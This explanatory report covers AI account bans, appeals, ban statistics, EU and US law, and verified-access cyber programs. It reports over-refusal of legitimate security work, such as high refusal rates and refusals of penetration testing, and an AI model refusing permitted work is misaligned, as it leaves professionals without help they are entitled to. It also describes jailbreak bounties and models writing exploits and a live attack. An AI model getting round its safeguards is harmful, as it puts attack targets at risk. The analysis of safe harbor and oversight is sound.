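Even a small chance of a ban can deter a lawful user from asking a question. Suppose an answer would save a writer half an hour, worth $20 to her, and losing her account with three years of notes would cost her $10,000. Asking is worthwhile only if she thinks the chance of a ban is below 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. The true chance may be a hundred times lower, but she can only guess at it from rumors and screenshots. If she also fears a visit from the police, an even smaller chance will deter her.

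Vague rules make a novelist avoid more topics. She may drop a violent narrator if she doesn't know whether it counts as glorifying violence, whereas a rule against only working bomb instructions would let her write everything else with confidence. A ban without a useful explanation has a similar effect on everyone who hears about it, because they can't tell which of the banned person's questions caused it.

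A company can reduce self-censorship without loosening its rules. It could publish examples of dark fiction it allows, along with the number of accounts it closes for violence and the share it restores. Attackers would learn something from examples near the limit, so the examples should show permitted scenes and leave out the signals the classifier uses.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known measurement of a chilling effect online concerns government surveillance. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from the contractor Edward Snowden that showed how widely the US National Security Agency collected internet data. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) examined whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia.

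Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He collected their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, then fitted one trend to the months before the revelations and another to the months after. Views fell at once by nearly 30%, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. A simpler comparison of average traffic gives a drop of about 20%. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

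The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent many readers to articles on terrorism shortly before the revelations, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Penney left the article on Hamas out of his main analysis because fighting in Gaza had caused large spikes in its traffic, which shows how strongly news can affect the total for such a small set of articles. The view counts also excluded the growing number of readers on mobile phones. The comparison articles help account for the missing phone readers, but they can't rule out the influence of news that affected only the terrorism articles.

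Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. After the revelations, people searched Google less for terms that others had rated as likely to get a searcher into trouble with the US government. Since two studies using different data found effects in the same direction, it is fairly likely that some people changed their behavior.

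For *Chilling Effects* (2013), the writers' organization PEN America surveyed 520 American writers about surveillance. It found that 16% had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance, and another 11% had seriously considered doing so. These writers reported their own behavior, and those who worried most may have been the most likely to answer. The survey is good evidence that many writers were afraid, but weaker evidence of how many books or articles went unwritten.

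No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured a comparable change in what people ask chatbots, and Penney's 30% can't simply be applied to them. The effect could be larger for chatbot users, who may lose years of work along with their accounts, whereas Wikipedia readers need no account and risked only their privacy. It could also be smaller, because many chatbot users may not know that anyone monitors them.

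OpenAI could run much of this study with data it already has. News of the closed Tumbler Ridge account broke in February 2026, so the company could count harmless questions about violence before and after that date and compare them with questions on neutral subjects. It would need to exclude questions about the shooting itself, which presumably rose sharply. It would also need to find out whether missing users had stopped asking or had moved to another chatbot, since those who moved were not silenced.

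### People who test the safeguards

Unlike novelists, independent safety testers often have to break the rules to do their work. To find out whether a model will help make a weapon, a tester tries to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's policy forbids this without prior authorization, so a tester who doesn't have it risks a ban for doing useful work. The assurance that the cruelty rule doesn't cover model testing does not extend to this rule.

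Reid Southen, a film concept artist, reported that the image company Midjourney closed his account after he showed that its system could reproduce frames from well-known films. He and Gary Marcus described the tests in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024.

Two months later, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find, and not to suspend those people's accounts. Because a company might be tempted to exclude its critics, Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or that the company could offer a transparent appeal.

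Companies have since adopted parts of this, mostly for people they choose. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to make GPT-5 answer all of the company's biological safety questions with a single jailbreak, but participants had to apply and sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic has run similar contests through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. In January 2026 HackerOne also introduced standard wording that companies can use to promise protection to good-faith AI testers, though it helps only those who test the systems of companies that adopt it.

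These programs protect invited testers who look for flaws the company has asked about. They offer little protection to a journalist who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers, or to a researcher whose findings the company would rather not see. A general promise to protect testers would cover both, but attackers could then claim to be testers as easily as they claim to be novelists.

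However, a tester can offer better evidence than a claim by registering a test plan in advance and sending the company a full report within days. Few attackers would want to do this. A company could promise to restore the account of anyone who does both, while still blocking the dangerous answers during the test. An outside body would have to judge disputed cases, because the testers who most need protection are those whose reports embarrass the company.

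## Running and judging an appeals process

When an AI company bans a safety tester, a novelist or a security researcher, the way to regain access is to appeal. Whether an appeal corrects a mistaken ban depends on what the company tells the user, who reviews the decision and how long the review takes.

The table compares the three largest Western providers. Its sources are Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages and Google's statement of 30 November 2026, which NDTV Profit reprinted in *Can Gemini Or Antigravity Policy Violation Affect Your Entire Google Account?*

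| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Email | "May" notify the user, with reasons | Warning before it disables an AI service |
| Data after a ban | Self-service export, sometimes restricted | Request through a privacy portal | Files kept during a temporary lock |
| Filing | Form behind the login | Link in the email, or a web form | Text-message check, then an appeal |
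| Reviewer | Safeguards team | A human agent, by its report for 2024 | Not stated |
| Deadline | None | None in general; a target in the UK | None stated |
| Refund for lost time | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

### Notice and reasons

A malware analyst might lose an account after pasting in a program that steals passwords. If the company identifies the program and the date it was uploaded, the analyst can explain where the file came from and send the client's request for help. An analyst told only that the ban was for "cyber abuse" has to guess which of several hundred conversations caused it.

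Real notices are often vague. When Anthropic cut off the Argentine payments company Belo in April 2026, its notice cited a high volume of "signals" that violated its usage policy but named no rule, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) does not appear to promise that everyone will be notified. A Russian news report, *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026), describes a ChatGPT subscriber on the $200 plan who learned of a ban from an error message at login. The subscriber suspected that connecting through servers in several countries had triggered the ban, but this has not been confirmed.

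Companies have a good reason to say little about why they banned an account. A spammer with 1,000 accounts can change one thing at a time, such as the payment card or the number of messages per hour, and compare the ban notices. If each notice names the signal that led to the ban, the spammer soon learns what to change.

That argument is strong for technical signals and much weaker for content. Both the analyst and a real malware author know what they uploaded, so naming the rule and the conversation reveals little. But a misuser with ten bad conversations would learn which one the company noticed and which disguises worked. A company could reasonably name the rule and the date in most cases, withhold the signals that link accounts to each other, and say less when it suspects something very dangerous. Whoever hears the appeal should always see everything, including what the company withholds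 from the user.

Saying too little also makes appeals less useful to the company. A user who doesn't know the accusation can't supply the document that would answer it. In *Account Deactivated* (rvarella, June 2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, a banned user asks how to disprove an accusation they don't understand. OpenAI's support staff had confirmed that a fault had wrongly closed some accounts. They first suggested a second appeal, then told this user that a team had reviewed the account, the ban stood and they could give no more information. The thread doesn't show whether the fault had affected this account.

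### Keeping the data and filing the appeal

Data access should not depend on winning the appeal. Losing saved work, such as three years of notes, is often the worst part of a ban, and returning it rarely helps anyone do harm. Anthropic's self-service export is the most direct of the three arrangements. Its restrictions make sense for a file of working malware, but they make much less sense for the same person's tax questions. OpenAI's support staff did not point rvarella to the privacy portal, which requires a separate request, until the end of the exchange.

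Anthropic requires users to log in before they can reach its appeal form. This confirms that the person appealing has access to the account, but users whose accounts have been stolen may be unable to log in. OpenAI accepts appeals through a link in its email or a public form, and asks for account numbers, context about the user's work and the dates of any suspected break-in. Users who received no email must use its help chat.

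OpenAI also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending "manifestly unfounded" notices. It needs some defence against people who flood it with complaints. But a user given no reasons can't easily tell whether an appeal is well founded, so the warning may deter some people who ought to appeal.

Users can contest a mistaken warning before it leads to a ban. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* explains how to appeal a warning, and Anthropic accepts objections to warnings by email. Early appeals matter most for heavy users, who accumulate more false flags. For example, a penetration tester who gets one false strike removed may avoid a later ban.

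### A second look by someone new

An appeal adds little if the second reviewer only checks that the first one followed the procedure. Anthropic told Belo in its ban notice that staff had already reviewed the automated signals "to validate our system's findings", but it later reversed the ban and apologised. If the notice was accurate, a human reviewer had accepted the system's mistaken finding before the ban took effect.

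An appeal should go to a reviewer who had no part in the first decision and who forms a view before reading the first reviewer's conclusion. The new reviewer also needs the full conversation, the authority to reverse the decision, and the user's explanation, which is often the only new evidence. A reviewer who sees only the same excerpt and classifier score as the first will probably reach the same answer.

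OpenAI reported for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account closures, and that the violations behind those closures were typically found by manual review. A wrongly banned user who appealed had therefore usually been misjudged by one person already. In its 2026 description of violence cases, OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome". That may just be loose phrasing, but a reviewer who took it literally would start by assuming the ban was right.

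Users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. The Russian report describes a customer of about four years who says OpenAI rejected one appeal within a few minutes and another in about a minute. The recruiter whose account OpenAI closed over résumés got a form reply saying the company would consider no further appeals. A rejection in about a minute is better evidence that software made the decision than a form reply is, because a person would hardly have had time to open the case, while people use templates too.

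Proper review is expensive, though probably affordable. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. Spending 15 minutes on each would take 99,500 hours, which is about six months of full-time work for 110 people. Software could reduce this work by sorting appeals and restoring accounts that were obviously banned by mistake, while a person makes every decision to reject an appeal.

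### Deadlines

None of the three companies sets a general deadline. Anthropic asks for patience because of a backlog, and OpenAI promises only to respond "as promptly as possible". But OpenAI's *UK Online Safety Act* sets a target of 10 business days for reviewing British users' reports, appeals and complaints, with more time for complex cases. OpenAI evidently thinks it can usually meet that target in the UK, so it is harder to see why it sets no target for users elsewhere.

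Two weeks is still a long time for someone who uses the system for paid work. Missing the deadline also needs to have a consequence, so that the company has a reason to meet it. One option is to restore the account provisionally once the deadline passes, with stricter blocks than usual. A banned attacker could exploit this by appealing and waiting, so the company would need an exception for suspected weapons work, child abuse or planned violence. For most other bans, the blocks would stop much of the harm while letting the user return to ordinary work.

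### Restoration, refunds and the next mistake

OpenAI says it reverses the action when an appeal succeeds. To reverse it fully, the company has to unlock the login, reopen any other accounts it closed, unblock any phone number it barred and remove any strikes it recorded. Otherwise the next false flag may get the account closed again.

Refunds are a weak point in appeals processes. In *Account Deactivated in Error*, a British developer reports losing access to a $200 ChatGPT plan bought on 4 March 2026. The developer's apps had users in other countries, and their locations may have caused the ban. A company that upholds such a ban may have grounds to keep the money, but one that reverses it should clearly refund the lost days. The companies' appeal pages don't offer this refund.

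The company can also learn about its monitor from each overturned ban. Suppose one rule closed 10,000 accounts, 300 owners appealed, and the company restored 240 accounts. The rule was wrong in 80% of the appealed cases, so the company should recheck the other 9,700 without waiting for appeals. In June 2026 OpenAI instead asked users who might have been affected by its fault and were still locked out to open support tickets.

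Training the classifier directly on overturned bans as examples of harmless use would be risky, because some of those appeals came from misusers who told a convincing story. People who appeal are also probably more fluent, more persistent and more dependent on the product than those who don't, so the classifier would improve mainly for them. It is safer to first record why each ban was wrong. Misread conversations call for better training data, but wrongly linked accounts and careless reviewers need different fixes.

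### Anthropic's figures

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the numbers of bans, appeals and overturned bans together. It reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
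| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals both rose about eightfold, while overturns rose about 25-fold. Neither the 0.37% in the last column nor the 10.6% in the column before it is Anthropic's rate of wrongful bans.

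Most banned users never appeal. In early 2026 there was one appeal for every 29 bans, and a ban that nobody contests can't be overturned. Some users who don't appeal know they broke the rules. Others may not have seen the ban email, may not expect an answer, or may have moved to another chatbot.

The total also mixes very different kinds of bans. In August 2025, Anthropic described enforcement only against violations of its usage policy (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). The count may have become broader, or Anthropic may have described it more fully. The wording stayed the same through the jump in 2026, so the earlier change in wording can't explain the jump by itself.

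A region ban is unrelated to hacking or weapons. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) cites users who say Anthropic blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. If that is right, some of these bans could be wrongful even under the region rule, because a passport shows citizenship, not residence. Mass-created accounts could add even more to the total, since a spammer may open thousands and appeal none of the bans. Anthropic gives no breakdown, so it is unclear how many of the 11.4 million were mass-created.

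Reviewers make mistakes in both directions as well. Let *V* be the number of overturns, *c* the share of those that were correct, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *r* the share of their appeals that reviewers grant. The number of wrongful bans is then

*V* × *c* / (*a* × *r*)

Suppose *V*, the number of overturned bans, is 42,000. If 80% of overturns were correct, 80% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers granted 90% of those appeals, there were about 47,000 wrongful bans, or 0.4% of all bans. If every overturn was correct but only 20% of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers granted half of those appeals, there were 420,000, or 3.7%. If 8 million of the bans were of mass-created accounts, those 420,000 would be 12% of the remaining bans. All these assumptions are consistent with the published figures.

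The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic might have made more mistakes, or its reviewers might have become better at finding them. A single faulty rule could also account for the rise. If one rule had led to 30,000 of the successful appeals, then 12,000 of the remaining 368,000 appeals would have succeeded, which is 3.3%, the same as six months earlier. Appeals still waiting for an answer at the end of June would lower the published rate.

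Social media companies reverse their decisions on appeal more often than Anthropic does. According to the European Commission, they have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under EU law. Maynard, in *DSA appeals*, calculates a rate of 39.1% for the largest platforms in late 2025, counting only decided complaints on platforms that disclosed outcomes. Most of those decisions presumably concern posts or videos, which a reviewer can judge in seconds. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that it makes fewer mistakes or that it corrects fewer of them.

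### What a random audit would add

A company can estimate how many of its bans are wrongful by reviewing a random sample of all bans, whether or not the user appealed. Suppose fresh reviewers examine 2,000 bans and find 60 wrongful. The estimated rate is 3%, plus or minus about 0.75 percentage points at 95% confidence. Across 11.4 million bans, that is roughly 260,000 to 430,000 people wrongly banned.

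A simple random sample of bans might consist mostly of spam accounts. To learn about security workers, the company should draw a separate sample for each ban reason, such as 500 bans for cyber abuse and 500 for biology. It could then weight the results by the number of bans in each group to get an overall rate. A sample of rejected appeals would show how many innocent people had their appeals rejected.

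The auditors would also make mistakes, since the conversation may not reveal whether a tester had permission. Having two people judge each case separately would catch some of these mistakes. In doubtful cases, the auditors could ask the banned user for evidence. Some bans would remain undecidable, and reporting those as a separate share is more honest than counting them all as correct.

OpenAI and Google would need such an audit even more, because they publish less. The headline figures on OpenAI's transparency page cover government requests and child safety, but not bans, appeals or overturns. OpenAI also releases spreadsheets of moderation data for EU users. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these count warnings as suspensions, and count each action separately when OpenAI takes several over one piece of content. The suspension total would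 therefore overstate how many people lost access, and it can't be compared with Anthropic's worldwide count. Google seems to publish no comparable figures for Gemini. Maynard notes that Google logged 17.8 million Search complaints in late 2025 but didn't disclose the outcome of any of them.

### When a whole organization loses access

Belo lost more than 60 Claude accounts at once on 18 April 2026. According to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*, its chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained publicly that staff had lost their integrations and conversation histories, and that the only way to appeal was a Google Form. More than 15 hours after his post spread, he announced that Anthropic had restored access. He called the ban a false positive, and Anthropic apologised by email for the inconvenience.

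An employee of an agricultural technology company described a similar ban the same month (alpinisme, in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*). About 70 people received suspension emails, each with a link for an individual appeal, so the writer first thought the ban was personal. Nobody had warned the company's administrators. The company's separate API account kept working and the company received a renewal bill, but the administrators could no longer log in to check it. A day and a half later they had heard nothing. The writer wondered whether conversations about fertilizer, which can also be used in bombs, had caused the ban.

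Anthropic has not given its side of the agricultural case, and one of the 70 users may have broken the rules. But closing all the accounts punishes dozens of people for what one of them did and gives a resentful employee an easy way to disrupt the business.

A company-wide ban can still be right, for example when criminals set up a shell company and buy 60 seats, because banning them one by one would leave the others active. If one user at an established business with a verified web address and years of payments misuses the service, the provider could suspend that user, tell the administrators, and extend the ban only if the administrators ignore the problem or other users join in.

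According to Anthropic's current help page, when the company pauses an organization over unusual activity, members whose own accounts are in good standing can see which organization is on hold and click "Request a review". This is clearer than 70 individual forms, but the review has no deadline.

### Google's mistaken lockout

A ban from Google can do more harm than one from Anthropic or OpenAI, because the same account may hold a person's email and photos and receive password resets for other services. On 28 November 2026 the developer Noah Dunnagan posted that Google had disabled his account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google's coding app Antigravity had required an identity check before he could use its models, and that Google disabled the account while he was trying to complete the check.

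The account was a secondary one that he had not used for some time. Infobae's *Google resuelve el bloqueo erróneo de cuentas de Gmail* (2026) reports that he had returned to it to redeem a free trial. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Google admits it's been banning accounts by mistake*, Google said the account might have been created by a bot. Google also offered an appeal and a data download before deletion in October 2027.

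Employees of Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, saw the post and intervened. Dunnagan had the account back in under 17 hours. Google then admitted "a mistake on our part" and blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, confirmed that Antigravity use had not caused the lockout (ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026)).

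Google says it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity, then disables only that service. This contradicts many developers, who had taken the post as proof that they could lose access to Gmail for using Gemini. Disabling only one service avoids much of the damage of a wrongful ban, although users are still exposed to mistakes by Google's other security systems.

Google also expanded its use of text-message checks so that more people could unlock their own accounts. These checks suit suspected hijackings, where Google needs to confirm that the rightful owner is using the account. They can't settle a dispute over misuse, because a malware analyst and a malware author can both pass them.

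Belo and Dunnagan got quick answers after their posts went viral, while the agricultural company, which got far less attention, was still waiting when its employee wrote. These few public cases can't show how much publicity helps, because quick, quiet reversals rarely make the news. The companies could settle this by publishing the median time to a decision and the share of appeals that take more than a month.

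### What the law requires

The strongest rules come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 17 requires a hosting service, which stores material for its users, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it suspends an account over that material. The statement must give the facts, the rule applied, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which partly addresses the worry that explaining bans teaches spammers how to evade them.

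Two further duties apply only to online platforms, meaning hosting services that spread users' material to the public. Article 20 requires them to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision and bars them from deciding those complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the company.

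Chatbots fit these categories badly. Anthropic may store a private conversation with Claude, but it doesn't publish it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the act. Its overview mentions blocking harmful web addresses in search and acting against accounts, but it doesn't list which aspects are covered. A banned Claude user can't tell from the overview whether the act gives them a right to complain. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers ChatGPT, its search function, the GPTs that users build and share, the developer forum and the video generator Sora, but OpenAI describes a right to challenge only "certain moderation decisions".

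On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* puts the EU audience of ChatGPT's search at about 185.6 million people a month, above the threshold of 45 million. Anthropic said in late 2025 that it was well below the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

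The designation may help banned users less than it appears to. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that the act does not place search engines in any of its three basic categories, and Articles 20 and 21 refer to platforms. OpenAI will still have to assess risks to users' fundamental rights and pay for independent audits, and those audits could cover wrongful bans. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions to stay open until the Commission begins to supervise.

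Outside review has only partly worked, even for social media. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, issued more than 10,000 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, RTÉ reports. More than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions went against the platforms, according to Irish Legal News' *Social media platforms failing to co-operate with dispute settlement body*. But in the vast majority of account suspension cases, platforms don't supply the content it needs to make a judgment, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). This problem would be worse for chatbots, where the evidence is a private conversation. The user could solve part of the problem by consenting to the conversation's release, provided the company has kept it.

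EU data protection law, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a platform. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented, but it must then let the person get human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

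Whether a ban counts as significant probably depends on the user. Losing the main tool of one's trade may well count, while losing a free account that holds a few recipes might not. A company also can't avoid the article just by having someone click "confirm". In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that Uber's human involvement in closing some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic. The GDPR also entitles people, including banned users, to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month.

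American law requires very little of a chatbot provider that bans a customer. The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, and no general federal law obliges a provider to give reasons or hear an appeal. Texas requires large social media platforms to explain removals and take complaints, but it defines them as services where users post to each other, which hardly describes a private chat with Claude. A banned customer must rely mainly on the contract, which favours the company. Anthropic's API terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms, allow the company to end access for any reason on 30 days' written notice.

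US law does require reasons in other settings, such as lending. A lender that rejects a loan application must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell them how to get them, even though fraudsters also apply for loans.

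## Verifying professionals and relaxing blocks for them

A penetration tester who successfully appeals a ban will go on writing exploits, so the account may soon be flagged again. With trusted access, the company checks who the tester is beforehand and stops blocking some of the tester's work.

### What verification adds to the request

Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a working exploit and 500 of them are attackers (these numbers are invented). If the company has only the request to go on, each user has a 5% chance of being an attacker. If answering an attacker does 20 times as much harm as blocking a legitimate user, the company should block everyone, because 5% is just above the threshold of 1 in 21 (about 4.8%).

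Now the company offers to verify people who can prove that they work in security. Sixty percent of the legitimate users can do so, as can 2% of the attackers, who have forged documents, a stolen account or a real job in the field. The verified group contains 5,700 legitimate users and 10 attackers, so the chance that a verified user is an attacker is under 0.2%. The company should answer these users unless a harmful answer does more than 570 times as much harm as a wrongful block.

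The unverified group contains 3,800 legitimate users and 490 attackers, so its chance of misuse rises from 5% to 11%, although nobody in it has changed their behavior. Verification therefore gives the company a reason to relax its blocks for verified users and tighten them for everyone else, including thousands of honest people who lack the right documents.

The calculation also explains why companies have several tiers. If a more capable model's harmful answers did 10,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block, ten attackers among 5,710 verified users would be far too many. The company would need a stricter check for that model, which fewer legitimate users would pass.

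An identity document does little to separate testers from attackers, because attackers have them too. It mainly lets the company know whom to hold responsible and recognize a banned person who comes back. A professional record, such as a testing certificate or public credit for finding a flaw, is much better evidence that someone tests for a living. A statement of purpose is easy to invent, but reviewers can later compare it with what the user did.

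OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates the effect of trusted access with a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 flagged the chat or offered something safer, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a practice server to run it on. It declined to attack a live address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive version, built that attack as well.

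The request for the live attack included a named target but no sign of its owner's permission. The more permissive answer therefore depended entirely on what OpenAI had already established about the user.

### OpenAI's program in 2026

In February, OpenAI described Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot. Researchers who needed more access than identity verification gave them could ask to join an invitation-only program with more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited trusted users from stealing data, creating malware or testing systems without authorization.

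OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced in April that the program would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyze compiled programs without their source code. It gave the model first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and let the American and British governments' AI evaluators test its abilities and safeguards.

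The Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers followed in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates on leading models. OpenAI published results from its own test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
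|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue barely changed the result because it removed only the separate monitor's blocks, and GPT-5.6 Sol's own training still led it to refuse. For Red, OpenAI trained a different model. The test contains only advanced offensive work, so it doesn't measure how much Blue helps with malware analysis or incident response, the uses OpenAI recommends it for.

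OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to address refusals by GPT-5.6 Sol, such as refusals to do penetration testing of production systems. SiliconANGLE seems to have misread this in *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), which reported that customers couldn't use GPT-5.6-Cyber to find weak points in production systems.

Blue has become less useful since then. According to OpenAI, it reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on several newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. A defender with Blue access must choose between a newer model and a less restricted one. The August announcement offered both tiers to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue. They also lost API access to Blue on 20 November, a change announced in an email that Infobae's *OpenAI entrenará sus IA con chats de expertos en ciberseguridad*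 (2026) describes. They can still use Blue in Codex.

Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Max Justicz, a startup founder who looks for software flaws as a hobby, complained that OpenAI had recently "nerfed" Blue. The model he had used, GPT-5.6 Sol, is still on OpenAI's list of models with reduced refusals under Blue. OpenAI may have made a change it hasn't documented, or Justicz may just have been refused several times by chance.

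On 5 November OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model trained to find and validate exploitable flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability "Critical", one level above its predecessor's. Selected Red customers got access first, and Red organizations need separate approval to use the model.

### Anthropic's program in 2026

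Anthropic began with two separate programs. In April it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, to a small group of organizations that secure the world's most critical software. The Cyber Verification Program offered other vetted applicants a single level of reduced safeguards on the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models.

In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to widen the program and described a way to help defenders without exempting them from any blocks. A business customer can have Mythos 5 scan its code and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never talks to the model, so can't ask it for an exploit. This removes much of the risk, but the list would also help a thief who uploaded someone else's code.

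On 6 October Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Existing members did not have to reapply. Glasswing members were to move to Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews every new organization with the US government.

The rules have kept changing. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* promised a decision or a request for more information within seven business days for every tier. The newer version sets separate response-time targets for Defense Access, Red Team Access and services for customers, but none for Specialized Access. Anthropic now also accepts applications from companies that build defensive products on Claude, provided their customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

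The table shows the rules of both programs as of December 2026.

| Tier | Who may apply | Evidence | Work unlocked | Still forbidden | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity or business verification; planned work | Malware analysis, incident response, sorting reported flaws | Testing without permission; access for customers | None given |
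| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Stronger verification and separate approval | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing without permission; access for customers | None given |
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business verification; planned work | Malware analysis, incident response, validating flaws | Penetration testing | Two days |
| Red Team | Organizations, up to 75 users | Business verification; proof of testing work | Penetration testing, exploit development | Testing critical infrastructure | Two weeks, currently longer |
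| Specialized | Organizations, up to 25 users | Permission to test critical systems; examples of work that Red Team Access blocks | Testing systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Physical damage, mass destruction of data | None |

In every tier, Anthropic also forbids extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent. Denial-of-service attacks flood a system with traffic until it fails. Banning them affects some legitimate work, because companies pay testers to find out whether their websites would survive one.

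### From application to renewal

An organization applies once, through an administrator, from the account where it plans to use the access. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a business fills in a form, then receives an email from Persona, an identity-checking company, asking it to verify the business. OpenAI then checks whether the organization is suitable and decides which tier it gets.

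Proof of profession matters more in the higher tiers. For Defense Access, an individual only has to pass the identity check, describe the work, attest to some account-security measures and accept the terms. Justicz says he joined Daybreak just by uploading a photo of his driver's license. OpenAI has since added account-security requirements, but those protect the account from thieves and do little to verify its owner's profession.

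Approval often has no immediate effect. With Daybreak, the administrator must enable the tier for particular people or projects, and anyone who signs in to Codex with ChatGPT must also switch it on before making a request. Leaving it off by default is sensible because most of a tester's work doesn't need it, but as a result an approved tester can still get blocked and not know why. Anthropic turns access on automatically for individuals and small teams, while larger customers have to assign it.

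Neither company's help pages describe a fixed term or renewal date for access. Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI required existing individual members to meet new account-security rules by 1 October to stay in its program. So members may face a new check when the rules change or their activity looks suspicious, but not necessarily when they leave the security profession. A company could fix this by making each approval expire when the evidence for it does, such as the member's testing certificate.

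### A small testing firm applies for Red Team Access

A hypothetical six-person firm has tested web applications for local businesses for three years and wants Claude to help write exploits during client engagements.

Red Team Access is open only to organizations on Anthropic's API or its Enterprise plan. If the firm uses the cheaper Team plan, it can get Defense Access at most, so it first sets up an API account with billing and then applies from there.

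An established firm could then prove its profession with a single document. Anthropic accepts membership in FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, or an accreditation such as CREST. Recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue also counts. This firm has none of these, so it must supply all of the following:

- A business registration at least one year old.
- Public information about its testing services, for which its own website will do.
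- Certificates in offensive security for at least two of its testers.
- A redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

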